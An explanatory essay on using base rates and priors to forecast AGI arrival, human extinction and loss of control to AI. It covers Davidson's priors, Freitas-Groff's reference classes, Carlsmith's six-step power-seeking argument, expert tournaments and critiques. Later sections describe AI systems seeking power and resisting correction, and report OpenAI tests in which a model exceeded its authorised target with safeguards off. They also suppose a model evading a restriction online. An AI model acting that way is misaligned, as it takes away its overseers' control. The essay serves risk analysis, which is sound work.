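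Someone else could start the count in 5000 BC, arguing that people have always tried to avoid work. That lowers the estimate to 0.2 per cent if a year in the Bronze Age counts as much as a modern one. If each year counts in proportion to its technological progress, the nearly 7,000 years before 1956 count as about 139 trials, and the estimate is 3.1 per cent.

### Where the first-trial probability comes from

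The first-trial probability therefore has the largest effect on the forecast, and Davidson uses four reference classes to choose it.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Davidson's view of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000, with estimates of 1/300 and 1/50 | Most informative |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
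| Transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

For the first class, Davidson lists 11 successful projects, which took a median of 75 years. The list leaves out projects that failed, so the more cautious estimate assumes a 25 per cent chance of success within a century, which corresponds to 1/300. The class of projects under way in 2020 is a check against absurd results. If scientists are working on ten transformative technologies, a prior applied to each should not imply that several will arrive every decade. Mathematical conjectures have the best data, but solving one is not much like building AGI.

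Davidson calls all four arguments fairly weak and settles on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, which gives forecasts for 2036 of 1.5 to 8.9 per cent. (A summary of the report, Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), gives the preferred first-trial probability as 4 per cent. That is roughly the resulting chance of AGI by 2036. A first-trial probability of 4 per cent would have meant even odds of AGI within 24 years.)

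Weak evidence is enough to reject a first-trial probability of 1/2, which is 50 times the top of this range. The record since 1956 also counts against it. Suppose someone in 1956 was equally confident in Laplace's prior and in one with a first-trial probability of 1/300. The chance of 64 failures is 1/65 under the first and 299/363, or 82 per cent, under the second. By the end of 2020, this person should have been 98 per cent confident in the second prior. The comparison is slightly unfair to Laplace's prior, because Davidson chose 1/300 knowing that research had failed so far.

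### Counting researchers or computing power

Treating each year as one trial gives 1957, when a handful of people worked on AI, the same weight as 2020, when many thousands did. Davidson therefore also considers two other definitions of a trial.

The first definition counts each 1 per cent increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI as one trial. Percentages suit a field in which nobody knows whether success will take ten times as much work as has been done or a thousand times as much. They also fit a common economic model of research, in which each 1 per cent increase in past work advances the technology by a fixed percentage. If the number of researchers grows by a steady percentage each year, the number of trials per year stays the same, and faster growth produces more trials per year.

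Davidson takes 4.3 per cent a year as normal growth, the average for American research since 1930, and uses the growth in published papers to estimate 11 per cent for AI. At those rates, one year of AI research is equivalent to about two and a half ordinary years. The 64 years up to 2020 count as about 159 trials, and the 16 years to 2036 as about 40. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then

40/(159 + 40 + 299) ≈ 8 per cent,

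or twice the figure from counting years. Faster growth adds failures to the record as well as future chances of success, but with a low first-trial probability the extra chances matter more.

The second kind of trial is a 1 per cent increase in the largest amount of computing power anyone has used to develop a single AI system. This amount grew enormously between 1956 and 2020, because the price of computing fell by a factor of about 100 billion and developers began to spend millions of dollars on a single system. The probability that each increase will produce AGI is harder to estimate, and Davidson tries several approaches.

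Davidson treats one doubling of AI research as equivalent to five doublings of computing power. This is based on OpenAI's finding that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for an image-recognition test by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. The total amount of AI research roughly doubled in that time.

Other approaches are based on biology. One assumes an even chance of AGI by the time developers use as much computing power on one system as a human brain uses in 30 years, or about 10²⁴ operations. Another assumes an even chance by 10⁴¹ operations, an estimate of the computation done by all nervous systems over the course of evolution. Davidson does not literally believe either assumption. The average across all the approaches is a 15 per cent chance of AGI by 2036.

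| Chance of AGI | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2036, counting years | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| By 2036, counting research | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| By 2036, counting computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| **By 2036, overall** | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| **By 2100, overall** | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The overall figures combine the three kinds of trial and include a 10 or 20 per cent initial chance that AGI is impossible. Laplace's rule, applied at the end of 2020 with calendar years as the trials, gives a 55 per cent chance of AGI by 2100, well above even the high estimate.

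The forecasts rise as the definition of a trial depends more on a theory of what drives progress. Counting years requires no knowledge of AI, but counting computing power assumes that it matters to progress. Davidson admits that the biological estimates depart somewhat from the plan of ignoring how AI works. The central forecast of 8 per cent therefore relies partly on assumptions about how AI works, and without them it would be closer to 4 per cent.

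### Was there ever a first trial?

A reader of *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, the version of Epoch AI's summary posted on the forum LessWrong, objected that AI research had no clear-cut first trial, let alone one with a sensible probability of success, and called the approach "useless".

The objection is right that nobody in 1957 was doing anything that could have produced AGI that year, and that later researchers built on earlier work. Davidson agrees that the trials are not literally real and suggests treating the prior as a description of how long AGI might take. A first-trial probability of 1/300 then means a 25 per cent chance that AGI takes less than a century, a 50 per cent chance that it takes less than three centuries, and a 20 per cent chance that it takes more than twelve centuries. People can argue about these claims without believing in trials. But the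 prior still makes the first year the most likely one, which is clearly wrong.

To correct this, Davidson also models AGI as a set of separate abilities, all of which researchers must achieve. The yearly chance of AGI then starts very low, rises for some decades and slowly declines. If the chance of success in the first century stays at 25 per cent, requiring two abilities raises the forecast for 2036 from 4.2 to 5.4 per cent, and requiring a hundred raises it to 6.9 per cent. The forecast rises because success was unlikely in the early years, so failure then is weaker evidence that AGI is hard.

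This result assumes that nobody knows how many of the abilities are still missing. Suppose instead that a forecaster knew that three were missing at the end of 2020, that progress on each was independent, and that Laplace's rule applied to each separately. The chance of achieving all three by 2036 would be (16/81)³, or 0.8 per cent, instead of 20 per cent. Knowing how many abilities were missing would have reduced the forecast by a factor of about 25, which is larger than the ratio between Davidson's high and low estimates.

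### A bold prior and a gloomy forecast

One can allow for the possibility that AGI is impossible by putting some weight on a success rate of exactly zero, as Haldane did for the sunrise. Combining this with Laplace's prior gives an odd result.

1. Start in 1956 with a 20 per cent chance that AGI is impossible, and use Laplace's prior for the other 80 per cent.
2. If AGI is impossible, 64 years of failure are certain. Under Laplace's prior, they have a probability of 1/65.
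3. The chance that AGI is impossible is now 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8/65), or 94 per cent.

Davidson, who gave this example in reply to a reader, reported 92 per cent. In either case, someone who starts with a 40 per cent chance that AGI will arrive in the first year ends up almost sure it never will. The table shows the results for other first-trial probabilities. All rows but the last match Davidson's published figures, and the last uses the same method.

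| First-trial probability if AGI is possible | Chance that AGI is impossible, after 64 failures | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 21% | 1.2% |
| 1/300 | 23% | 3.2% |
| 1/100 | 29% | 6.3% |
| 1/50 | 37% | 7.9% |
| 1/10 | 67% | 5.9% |
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 94% | 1.1% |

A more optimistic prior raises the forecast only up to a point. Beyond that, the years of failure are so surprising that impossibility explains them better, and Laplace's prior gives a lower forecast than a first-trial probability of 1/1,000. The uniform prior made deception look likely in the same way for the language model that passed 1,000 tests. The impossibility of human-level AI is even harder to accept, because the human brain shows that general intelligence is physically possible. Davidson considers such large shifts towards impossibility a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20.

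### The forecasts in December 2026

By December 2026, AI still could not do virtually every cognitive task as well as people, so AGI in Davidson's sense had not arrived. At the end of 2020, Laplace's rule gave a 92 per cent chance of no AGI in the next six years, and the prior with a first-trial probability of 1/300 gave 98 per cent. Six years without AGI are therefore a very weak test of the forecasts, favouring the second prior by a factor of only 1.07.

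Davidson had listed scientific research, writing a novel and running a company among the tasks on which AI was not close to human performance. By late 2026, AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had been trying to prove for decades. Yet over the same period, Laplace's estimate for the coming year fell from 1/66 to 1/72, and the estimate from the prior of 1/300 fell from 1/364 to 1/370. Both calculations count each of those years as another failure, regardless of how much progress researchers made.

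Davidson acknowledged this limitation, writing that for some people evidence about how close AGI is may be the most important evidence available. In 2021 that evidence seemed to justify lower forecasts for the next few years, because the best systems were far from human performance. Ruling out AGI before the end of 2025 reduced the central forecast for 2036 from 8 to 4.6 per cent, mostly because it left 11 years instead of 16. By 2026 the same kind of evidence justified higher forecasts. The forecast had probably been too high at first and too low later because it left out the mechanism.

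The assumptions about effort also went out of date. Davidson conservatively assumed that the most expensive training run by 2036 would use $100 million of computing power. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than that. When effort grows faster than expected, more trials have already failed, but more trials will also take place before any given future date.

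A forecast based on trends in capability can give a much earlier date. In AISI's two estimates for hacking, for example, the length of the tasks that models could do doubled every 4.7 or 8 months. Suppose that in December 2026 a model can reliably do tasks that take an expert a working day. Tasks that take a working year are about 250 times as long, or eight doublings away. Later models would reliably do them in early 2030 at the faster rate and in 2032 at the slower one.

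This extrapolation could fail in several ways. Progress may slow as computing power becomes harder to afford. Hacking tasks also have a clear measure of success, which running a company often lacks, so AI may improve much more slowly at other kinds of work. But even a sceptic who takes the trend seriously will end up far above the semi-informative prior. Suppose the sceptic sees only a 1 in 4 chance that the trend continues and extends to all cognitive work by 2036, and otherwise uses the prior of 1/300. After 70 years of failure, that prior gives a 10/379 chance of AGI by 2036, or 2.6 per cent. The total is

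(0.25 × 1) + (0.75 × 0.026) ≈ 27 per cent,

about ten times the figure from the prior alone. Davidson's own later work also relied more on mechanism. It modelled how AI automates more and more tasks, and it put AGI at around 2040.

Which prior has done better depends on the definition of AGI. Davidson's strict definition requires AI to match any human at virtually every task and to cost no more. A looser definition might require only that AI does most written work better than an average person, and many people would say this happened between 2021 and 2026. If they are right, the outcome would favour Laplace's rule, which gave AGI an 8.5 per cent chance of arriving in those six years, over the prior of 1/300, which gave it 1.6 per cent, by about five to one. A first-trial probability of 1/2 would still be no easier to defend. A forecaster could have chosen a higher first-trial probability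 for the easier goal, but Davidson concedes that the judgements behind the inputs are too rough to reflect small changes in the definition.

Someone who needs a date for a risk estimate can avoid part of this problem by forecasting when AI will have the specific ability that the harm requires. For computer worms, Halstead and Righetti asked when AI would let many more hackers write elite exploits. That question has a clearer answer than when AI will reach human level, and AI could give hackers this ability long before it can run a company.

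## Human extinction or loss of control to AI

Some AI researchers fear that AI could kill everyone or permanently take control of the world from people. The two dangers differ because people might survive under AI systems they could no longer overrule. Neither has happened, so the only data for Laplace's rule is the number of years without either event, and the estimate depends almost entirely on when the count starts.

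| Start of the count | Safe years by the end of 2026 | Chance in 2027 | Chance by the end of 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely used chatbots | 4 | 1/6 (17%) | 90% |
| AI research | 70 | 1/72 (1.4%) | 38% |
| The human species | about 300,000 | about 1 in 300,000 | about 1 in 6,800 |

The estimates for 2027 differ by a factor of 50,000, so the choice between counting years and counting months hardly matters here.

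Hardly any of these years count as trials, because the event could not have happened in them. For nearly all of the 300,000 years there were no computers, and the chatbots of 2022 were far too weak to overpower humanity. If we count only years with AI systems capable of overpowering humanity, the number of trials may still be zero. The rule then gives a 1/2 chance of the event in the first such year.

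Humanity's 300,000 years of survival are evidence about the risk from asteroids, volcanoes and diseases, which could have wiped people out at any time in that period. The bottom row would apply to AI only if AI were no more dangerous than these hazards, which is the point in dispute.

### Borrowing a record from other events

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff looked for groups of past events to which the arrival of superhuman AI might belong, and estimated how often such events lead to extinction. The table gives the results for a 50-year period.

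| Reference class | Range of estimates | Weighted average | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species far more capable than earlier ones | 0–67% | 6.7% | AI may not cause extinctions in the way that animals do |
| Inventions that looked threatening | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% | With no extinctions on record, the prior largely decides the answer |
| Consumer products with serious defects | Almost 0–59% | 2.3% | A faulty car is very unlike a superhuman AI |
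| AI systems so far | 0–0.1% | 0.07% | There are too few deaths to extrapolate from |
| Other alleged causes of extinction | 0–0.06% | 0.005% | Most of them, such as asteroids, do not pursue goals |

Freitas-Groff concludes that reasonable priors for extinction by 2070 run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages between 0.03 and 4 per cent. The higher average is the arithmetic mean of the estimates, which a few large values can dominate, and the lower is the geometric mean of the same estimates, which tiny values pull down. The choice of mean therefore changes the answer by a factor of more than 100. The estimates cover the 50 years after superhuman AI arrives, so treating them as chances by 2070 assumes that it arrived in about 2020. A later arrival would lower the chance of extinction by 2070.

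The class of highly capable species gets the most weight. About half of all species of large animals died out after humans arrived, so if superhuman AI is to humans as humans were to mammoths, the chance of extinction is about 1 in 2. But humans are only one of eight living species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven. Averaging over all eight gives 1 in 16, and averaging over the roughly 450 species of primate gives 1 in 900. All three estimates rest on the same extinctions, so choosing among them requires a view on whether superhuman AI would resemble humans in particular or a typical great ape or primate. It also matters that people will design the AI, whereas mammoths had no influence on how humans developed.

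The class of threatening inventions comes closest to Laplace's method. Freitas-Groff listed past inventions that people might reasonably have feared would cause extinction, and applied Jeffreys's prior to the fact that none did. This gives the next such invention a 1/(2n + 2) chance of causing extinction, where n is the number of past inventions. Three ways of counting separate inventions give about 7, 9 and 81, and chances of 6.3, 5 and 0.6 per cent. Laplace's rule would give 11, 9 and 1.2 per cent. Nine safe inventions are weak evidence that the risk is low, because if each had carried a 40 per cent risk of extinction, humanity would still have had a 1 per cent chance of surviving all nine.

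Freitas-Groff suggests treating the results from Jeffreys's prior as an upper bound, because that prior starts at one half and leaves out everything else people know, such as how long humanity has lasted. Like De Morgan's principle, this bound holds only if the missing knowledge is reassuring. Some of it may not be, because no earlier invention could make its own plans.

One way to estimate the risk is to extrapolate from the harm AI has already done, but Freitas-Groff found at most a few dozen incidents in which AI systems killed people, and fewer than ten on the most reasonable count. No standard curve fitted the data. Extending a bell curve to eight billion deaths gives a yearly chance of zero. A Pareto curve, which allows for rare extremes, gives as much as 1 in 10,000 if one counts victims of repression along with the dead.

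For loss of control, Freitas-Groff measured shares of resources. For example, humans use about half of the world's land, and companies hold more than half of its assets. Freitas-Groff used such figures to set a prior that superhuman AI would control between 5 and 60 per cent of the resources that people have now. These percentages are far above the averages for extinction, but they are not the chance of losing control. People still own the companies that hold those assets, and governments still regulate them. An AI that managed a quarter of the economy might also remain under human authority.

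### What survivors can learn from having survived

People can't observe human extinction in their own past, because no one would have survived it. In a 2010 paper, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this bias the "anthropic shadow". They argued that it leads us to underestimate the probability of any event that could have ended humanity when we rely on history, and that for events certain to do so, "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

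Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, reconstructs their main example. Suppose that in each period there is a 1/2 chance of a huge volcanic eruption, and that people survive only one eruption in ten. Among worlds that get through a period, the share that had an eruption is

(0.5 × 0.1)/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 1/11.

Survivors will therefore tend to find one eruption for every 11 periods, although the true rate is 5.5 times as high.

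Thomas accepts this arithmetic but denies that survivors should multiply their observed rate by 5.5, because their survival is also evidence. To see how the two effects combine, suppose survivors find one eruption in 11 periods and want to compare true rates of 1/2 and 1/11.

1. The chance of surviving 11 periods is 0.14 per cent if the true rate is 1/2, and 39 per cent if it is 1/11. Survival therefore favours the lower rate by about 281 to 1.
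2. Among survivors, the chance of finding exactly one eruption is 39 per cent if the true rate is 1/2, and 10 per cent if it is 1/11. This favours the higher rate by about 3.9 to 1.
3. Dividing 281 by 3.9 shows that all the evidence together favours the lower rate by about 72 to 1.

One head in 11 coin tosses would favour a 1/11 chance of heads over a 1/2 chance by the same amount, even though nobody's survival depends on the coin. The anthropic shadow seems important only if one skips step 1.

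A hypothetical Martian watching the Earth from a safe distance would survive an eruption that wiped out humanity, so it could estimate the danger from the observed frequency of eruptions without any correction. Thomas argues that a human who knows the same history has the same evidence about volcanoes and should reach the same answer. *against anthropic shadow*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also argues against a correction, though its author is "extremely uncertain".

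Some philosophers think people should reason as though they had once not known which of all the people who ever live they were. On this view, someone who then learns that they are a particular person should consider histories with fewer people more likely, such as those in which humanity goes extinct early. Thomas thinks ordinary estimates of chance should not depend on so strange a starting point, but expects this step to be controversial.

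If Thomas is right, as the worked example suggests, humanity's survival is good evidence that natural extinction is rare. If the natural risk were as high as 1 in 14,000 a year, a species would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years. But even if there is no anthropic shadow, years without AI are not evidence about the risk from AI. Any anthropic shadow would also hide extinction more than loss of control, because people might survive a loss of control and record it.

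### Six steps to a catastrophe

Someone who distrusts all these borrowed records can instead estimate the probability of each step that would lead to the harm, as SaferAI did for cyberattacks. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) does this for an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. Carlsmith starts from the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so an AI system that makes plans and has the wrong goals would have a reason to gain power and to resist people who tried to take it away.

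| Step, assuming that all the earlier ones happen | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People become able to build and afford AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand what power over people would bring | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
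| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 40 per cent for the third step reflects uncertainty in both directions. Current methods train a system to behave well on tests without directly controlling its goals. However, developers may catch most problems before release, and they would have reasons not to use a system they distrusted. The 40 per cent for the fifth step allows for people reacting to earlier failures with recalls, new laws or even worldwide bans.

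Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent in May 2022. Because the estimate is a product of many probabilities, small changes can add up, and multiplying each of the first five by 1.15 would double the product. Low and high values for the steps gave totals from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent with his mood.

Readers can update the probabilities in the chain as new evidence appears. Anyone who thinks that AI developers have already met the conditions in the first two steps can set both to 100 per cent, which gives an overall estimate of 9.9 per cent if the later steps stay the same. Laplace's rule has no factor that can be updated to reflect progress in AI.

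Critics object that multiplying steps biases the answer downwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of the dangers of AI, calls this the "multiple stage fallacy". People hesitate to call anything very probable, so splitting an argument into more steps lowers the total. Someone who gives every step 80 per cent ends up at 26 per cent after six steps and 7 per cent after twelve. People also struggle to imagine that the earlier steps have already happened when they estimate the next one. If AI systems had done a trillion dollars of damage, much else about the world would probably have gone wrong too, and the next step might look more likely than it does now. The catastrophe could also happen in a way that skips a step.

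Carlsmith grants all three points and would add a percentage point or two for the last. But using fewer steps has the opposite danger, because people can overlook how many separate things must go wrong for a single broad claim to be true. As a check, Carlsmith restated the argument in three steps, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. This is only weakly reassuring, since Carlsmith chose both sets of numbers and tried to make them consistent.

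The objection is most damaging to anyone who has no view about the steps, because multiplying their probabilities is useful only to the extent that people know something about them. Someone who, out of ignorance, gave each step a probability of one half would get 1/64 from the six-step version and 1/8 from the three-step one. D'Alembert's coin tosses raised the same problem. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides a closely related argument in yet another way, adding a separate claim that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use.

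### Experts and forecasters

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other dangers to estimate such risks alongside superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record of predicting short-term events. The two groups then tried to change one another's minds. The tournament ran from June to October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT.

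The median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12 per cent or more and a quarter gave 0.25 per cent or less, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave 1 per cent or more. The organisers' *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports median estimates for extinction from any cause of 6 per cent among experts in all fields and 1 per cent among superforecasters. Participants argued for months and could earn money for persuading others, but few changed their minds.

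A follow-up in 2023 brought together people who disagreed especially strongly about AI, with 11 in each camp. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) reports that the "concerned" group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 25 per cent, while the "skeptics" put it at 0.1 per cent. The organisers chose participants who disagreed, so the gap does not show how far apart experts are in general. Comparing the two groups is more useful for finding out why people disagree.

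Base rates explain some of the disagreement. The concerned group gave weight to the precedent of more intelligent species driving others to extinction, while the sceptics emphasised that sweeping changes tend to be slow. Freitas-Groff's averages for highly capable species and for other alleged causes of extinction differ by a factor of more than 1,200, so people who start from different reference classes could easily reach estimates that differ by a factor of 250.

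But neither group can have simply adopted one of those averages, because the concerned group's 25 per cent is nearly four times the average for capable species, and the sceptics' 0.1 per cent is almost 20 times the average for other alleged causes. According to Lohn, the concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, of which Carlsmith's is an example. The groups therefore disagreed about how far an untested explanation of how a catastrophe could happen should move an estimate away from a base rate. More years without a catastrophe will not resolve that quickly, because even the concerned group's estimate implies only about a 3 per cent chance of catastrophe in any eight-year period if the risk is constant.

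### The case for ignoring the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should disregard all such estimates. They see three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic, and think that each fails for extinction from AI.

A forecaster could count similar events, but in their view there are none. Extinct animals and past industrial revolutions are not evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A forecaster could instead reason from a theory, as astronomers do with asteroids. Astronomers can infer from thousands of small impacts how frequency falls with size, and use physics to estimate how large an asteroid would have to be to ruin harvests worldwide. Nobody has an equivalent theory of technological progress and government. The forecaster would therefore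 have to rely on personal judgement, supported only by their record on other questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why a good forecasting record does not show that someone can judge very rare events. One forecaster knows and reports the true probability of every event. Another also knows the true probabilities but never gives a figure below 1 per cent, and so exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Telling with confidence which forecaster was better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring method and about a trillion under another. Scoring can also encourage forecasters to exaggerate small risks, because the penalty for calling an event impossible can be infinite if it then happens.

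They suspect that the published estimates are too high for another reason. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to forecast it. Carlsmith admits to a similar problem, having discussed the subject mostly with friends and colleagues who were already concerned.

The spread of results from reference classes supports much of this case, since an analyst who can get 1 in 2 or 1 in 900 from the same extinct animals has not measured anything. Freitas-Groff answers a version of the objection by pointing out that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a very high or very low figure. Most of the classes here do not support even odds of extinction, and few make the risk small enough to ignore. This finding is modest, but it excludes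 some positions that people hold.

Defenders of forecasting add that governments have to act on some view of the risk. Words such as "negligible" also express an estimate, and people interpret them in very different ways. With numbers, people can see how opinions shift as evidence arrives, and forecasters have made useful predictions about wars that also lacked an obvious reference class. However, people could check those predictions within months, which nobody can do with a forecast of extinction.

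Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase the risk of extinction. A reader commenting on the essay asks how they can be confident of this if the risk is so hard to estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that help across a range of estimates, even if the risk is negligible. The reader replies that the policies should also help if the risk is high. With that addition the advice is sound, and it lets governments use the estimates to set a range of possibilities without relying on any one of them.

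Another reader argued that a single probability of AI catastrophe is a poor guide to how much any particular policy would achieve, and that better data would not fix this. Such a probability combines the danger with guesses about how hard people will work to avoid it. The chance of an asteroid strike is clear enough if one assumes that nobody tries to deflect the asteroid, but AI has no such baseline, because making a system do what its users want is part of building it.

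### Separating belief from plausibility

Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes that experts say how much they don't know as well as how likely they think a catastrophe is. The brief explains the idea with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank, and know nothing about the other three.

- **Belief** is the strength of the evidence for an outcome. One face in six definitely has a star, so your belief in rolling a star is 1/6.
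- **Plausibility** is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it. Two faces are definitely blank, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6.
- **Probability**, on Lohn's calculation, is 1/3, because one of the three faces you have seen has a star.

The chance of rolling a star could be anywhere from 1/6 to 4/6 because three of the die's faces are hidden. Laplace's rule gives a single figure by assuming that every possible number of stars on the die was equally likely beforehand. Each hidden face then has a (1 + 1)/(3 + 2) chance of having a star, or 2/5, and the chance of rolling one is (1 + 3 × 2/5)/6, or 37 per cent. Someone who gave each hidden face an even chance would get 42 per cent. All of these figures are reasonable, but none of them shows that half of the die is hidden.

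For AI, an expert would divide 100 per cent among the evidence for catastrophe, the evidence against it, and ignorance. The probability is the first figure divided by the sum of the first two, so it leaves out the ignorance. The concerned group's 25 per cent could therefore mean 25 per cent for, 75 per cent against and no ignorance, or 0.1 per cent for, 0.3 per cent against and 99.6 per cent ignorance. On the second reading, a catastrophe is almost entirely plausible although there is hardly any evidence for it, and an expert who instead split the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes would report a probability of 49.9 per cent.

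The concerned group and the sceptics may even have had the same belief in catastrophe. Lohn gives both groups 0.05 per cent for that belief, then assigns the sceptics much more evidence against catastrophe and the concerned group much more ignorance. This reproduces the sceptics' estimate of 0.1 per cent and the concerned group's estimate of 25 per cent. Nobody asked the two groups how ignorant they were, so this is only a possibility, and their stated reasons suggest that their beliefs did differ.

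Combining several experts' beliefs brings back some of the arbitrariness. Suppose one expert is 15 per cent certain of a catastrophe and another, with independent evidence, is 20 per cent certain. If both leave the rest of their belief uncommitted, their combined belief is 1 − (0.85 × 0.80), or 32 per cent. If both assign the rest to there being no catastrophe, a standard rule for combining evidence gives 4.2 per cent, while a popular alternative gives a belief of 3 per cent and a plausibility of 32 per cent. Lohn accepts that such methods can produce strange results, and recommends them mainly for communicating risk more clearly.

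Because no AI system has yet been capable of causing a catastrophe, a count of safe years supports a belief in catastrophe of about zero and a plausibility of about one. This describes the evidence better than 1/6 or 1 in 300,000 does. But a range from about zero to about one would do little to help a minister decide how much to spend on prevention, just as the possibilistic method could not distinguish between very different failure rates for the sunrise. Asking for belief and plausibility at each of Carlsmith's steps would be more useful, because it would show where further research might reduce the ignorance.

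### Near misses

O-ring erosion on early Shuttle flights was evidence about a disaster that had not yet happened, and failures to contain AI systems could be similar evidence. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol often went beyond its authorised target when its usual safeguards were off. Suppose a model did something similar on real websites by working around a restriction, and its developer noticed, found little damage and cut its test systems off from the internet.

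Such an incident would most directly support the third step of Carlsmith's chain, because it would suggest that developers can build a very useful system without fully controlling what it does. It would also be evidence against the fifth step, because the developer noticed the problem and changed its practices. Carlsmith expected warnings of this kind and thought the response might be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

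The two effects could offset each other, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that such an incident is twice as likely if the third step is true as if it is false. The probability of that step then rises from 40 to 57 per cent, and the total from 5.1 to 7.3 per cent. Suppose also that the developer's quick reaction is one and a half times as likely if the damage will be contained as if it will not. The probability of the fifth step then falls from 40 to 31 per cent, and the total to 5.6 per cent, so someone could learn a good deal from the incident and still end up close to their original estimate.

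The incident would be much weaker evidence about whether AI systems would seize lasting power. Access to a website helps with many goals, so working around a restriction to get it is a mild form of the behaviour that Carlsmith's argument predicts. Keeping power while governments try to take it back would require far greater abilities, and probably goals that extend well beyond a single task. A single incident also would not give a failure rate, because calculating one requires knowing how many times models encountered a restriction and stopped.

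Engineers could quantify every step from an O-ring warning to a disaster except the last. For AI, nobody knows how often a model that escapes a restriction then resists correction, or how often such resistance would spread beyond anyone's control. Experiments could measure some of these rates for models confined to a laboratory. The later steps depend on how companies and governments would respond to a much more capable system, which no experiment has yet tested.
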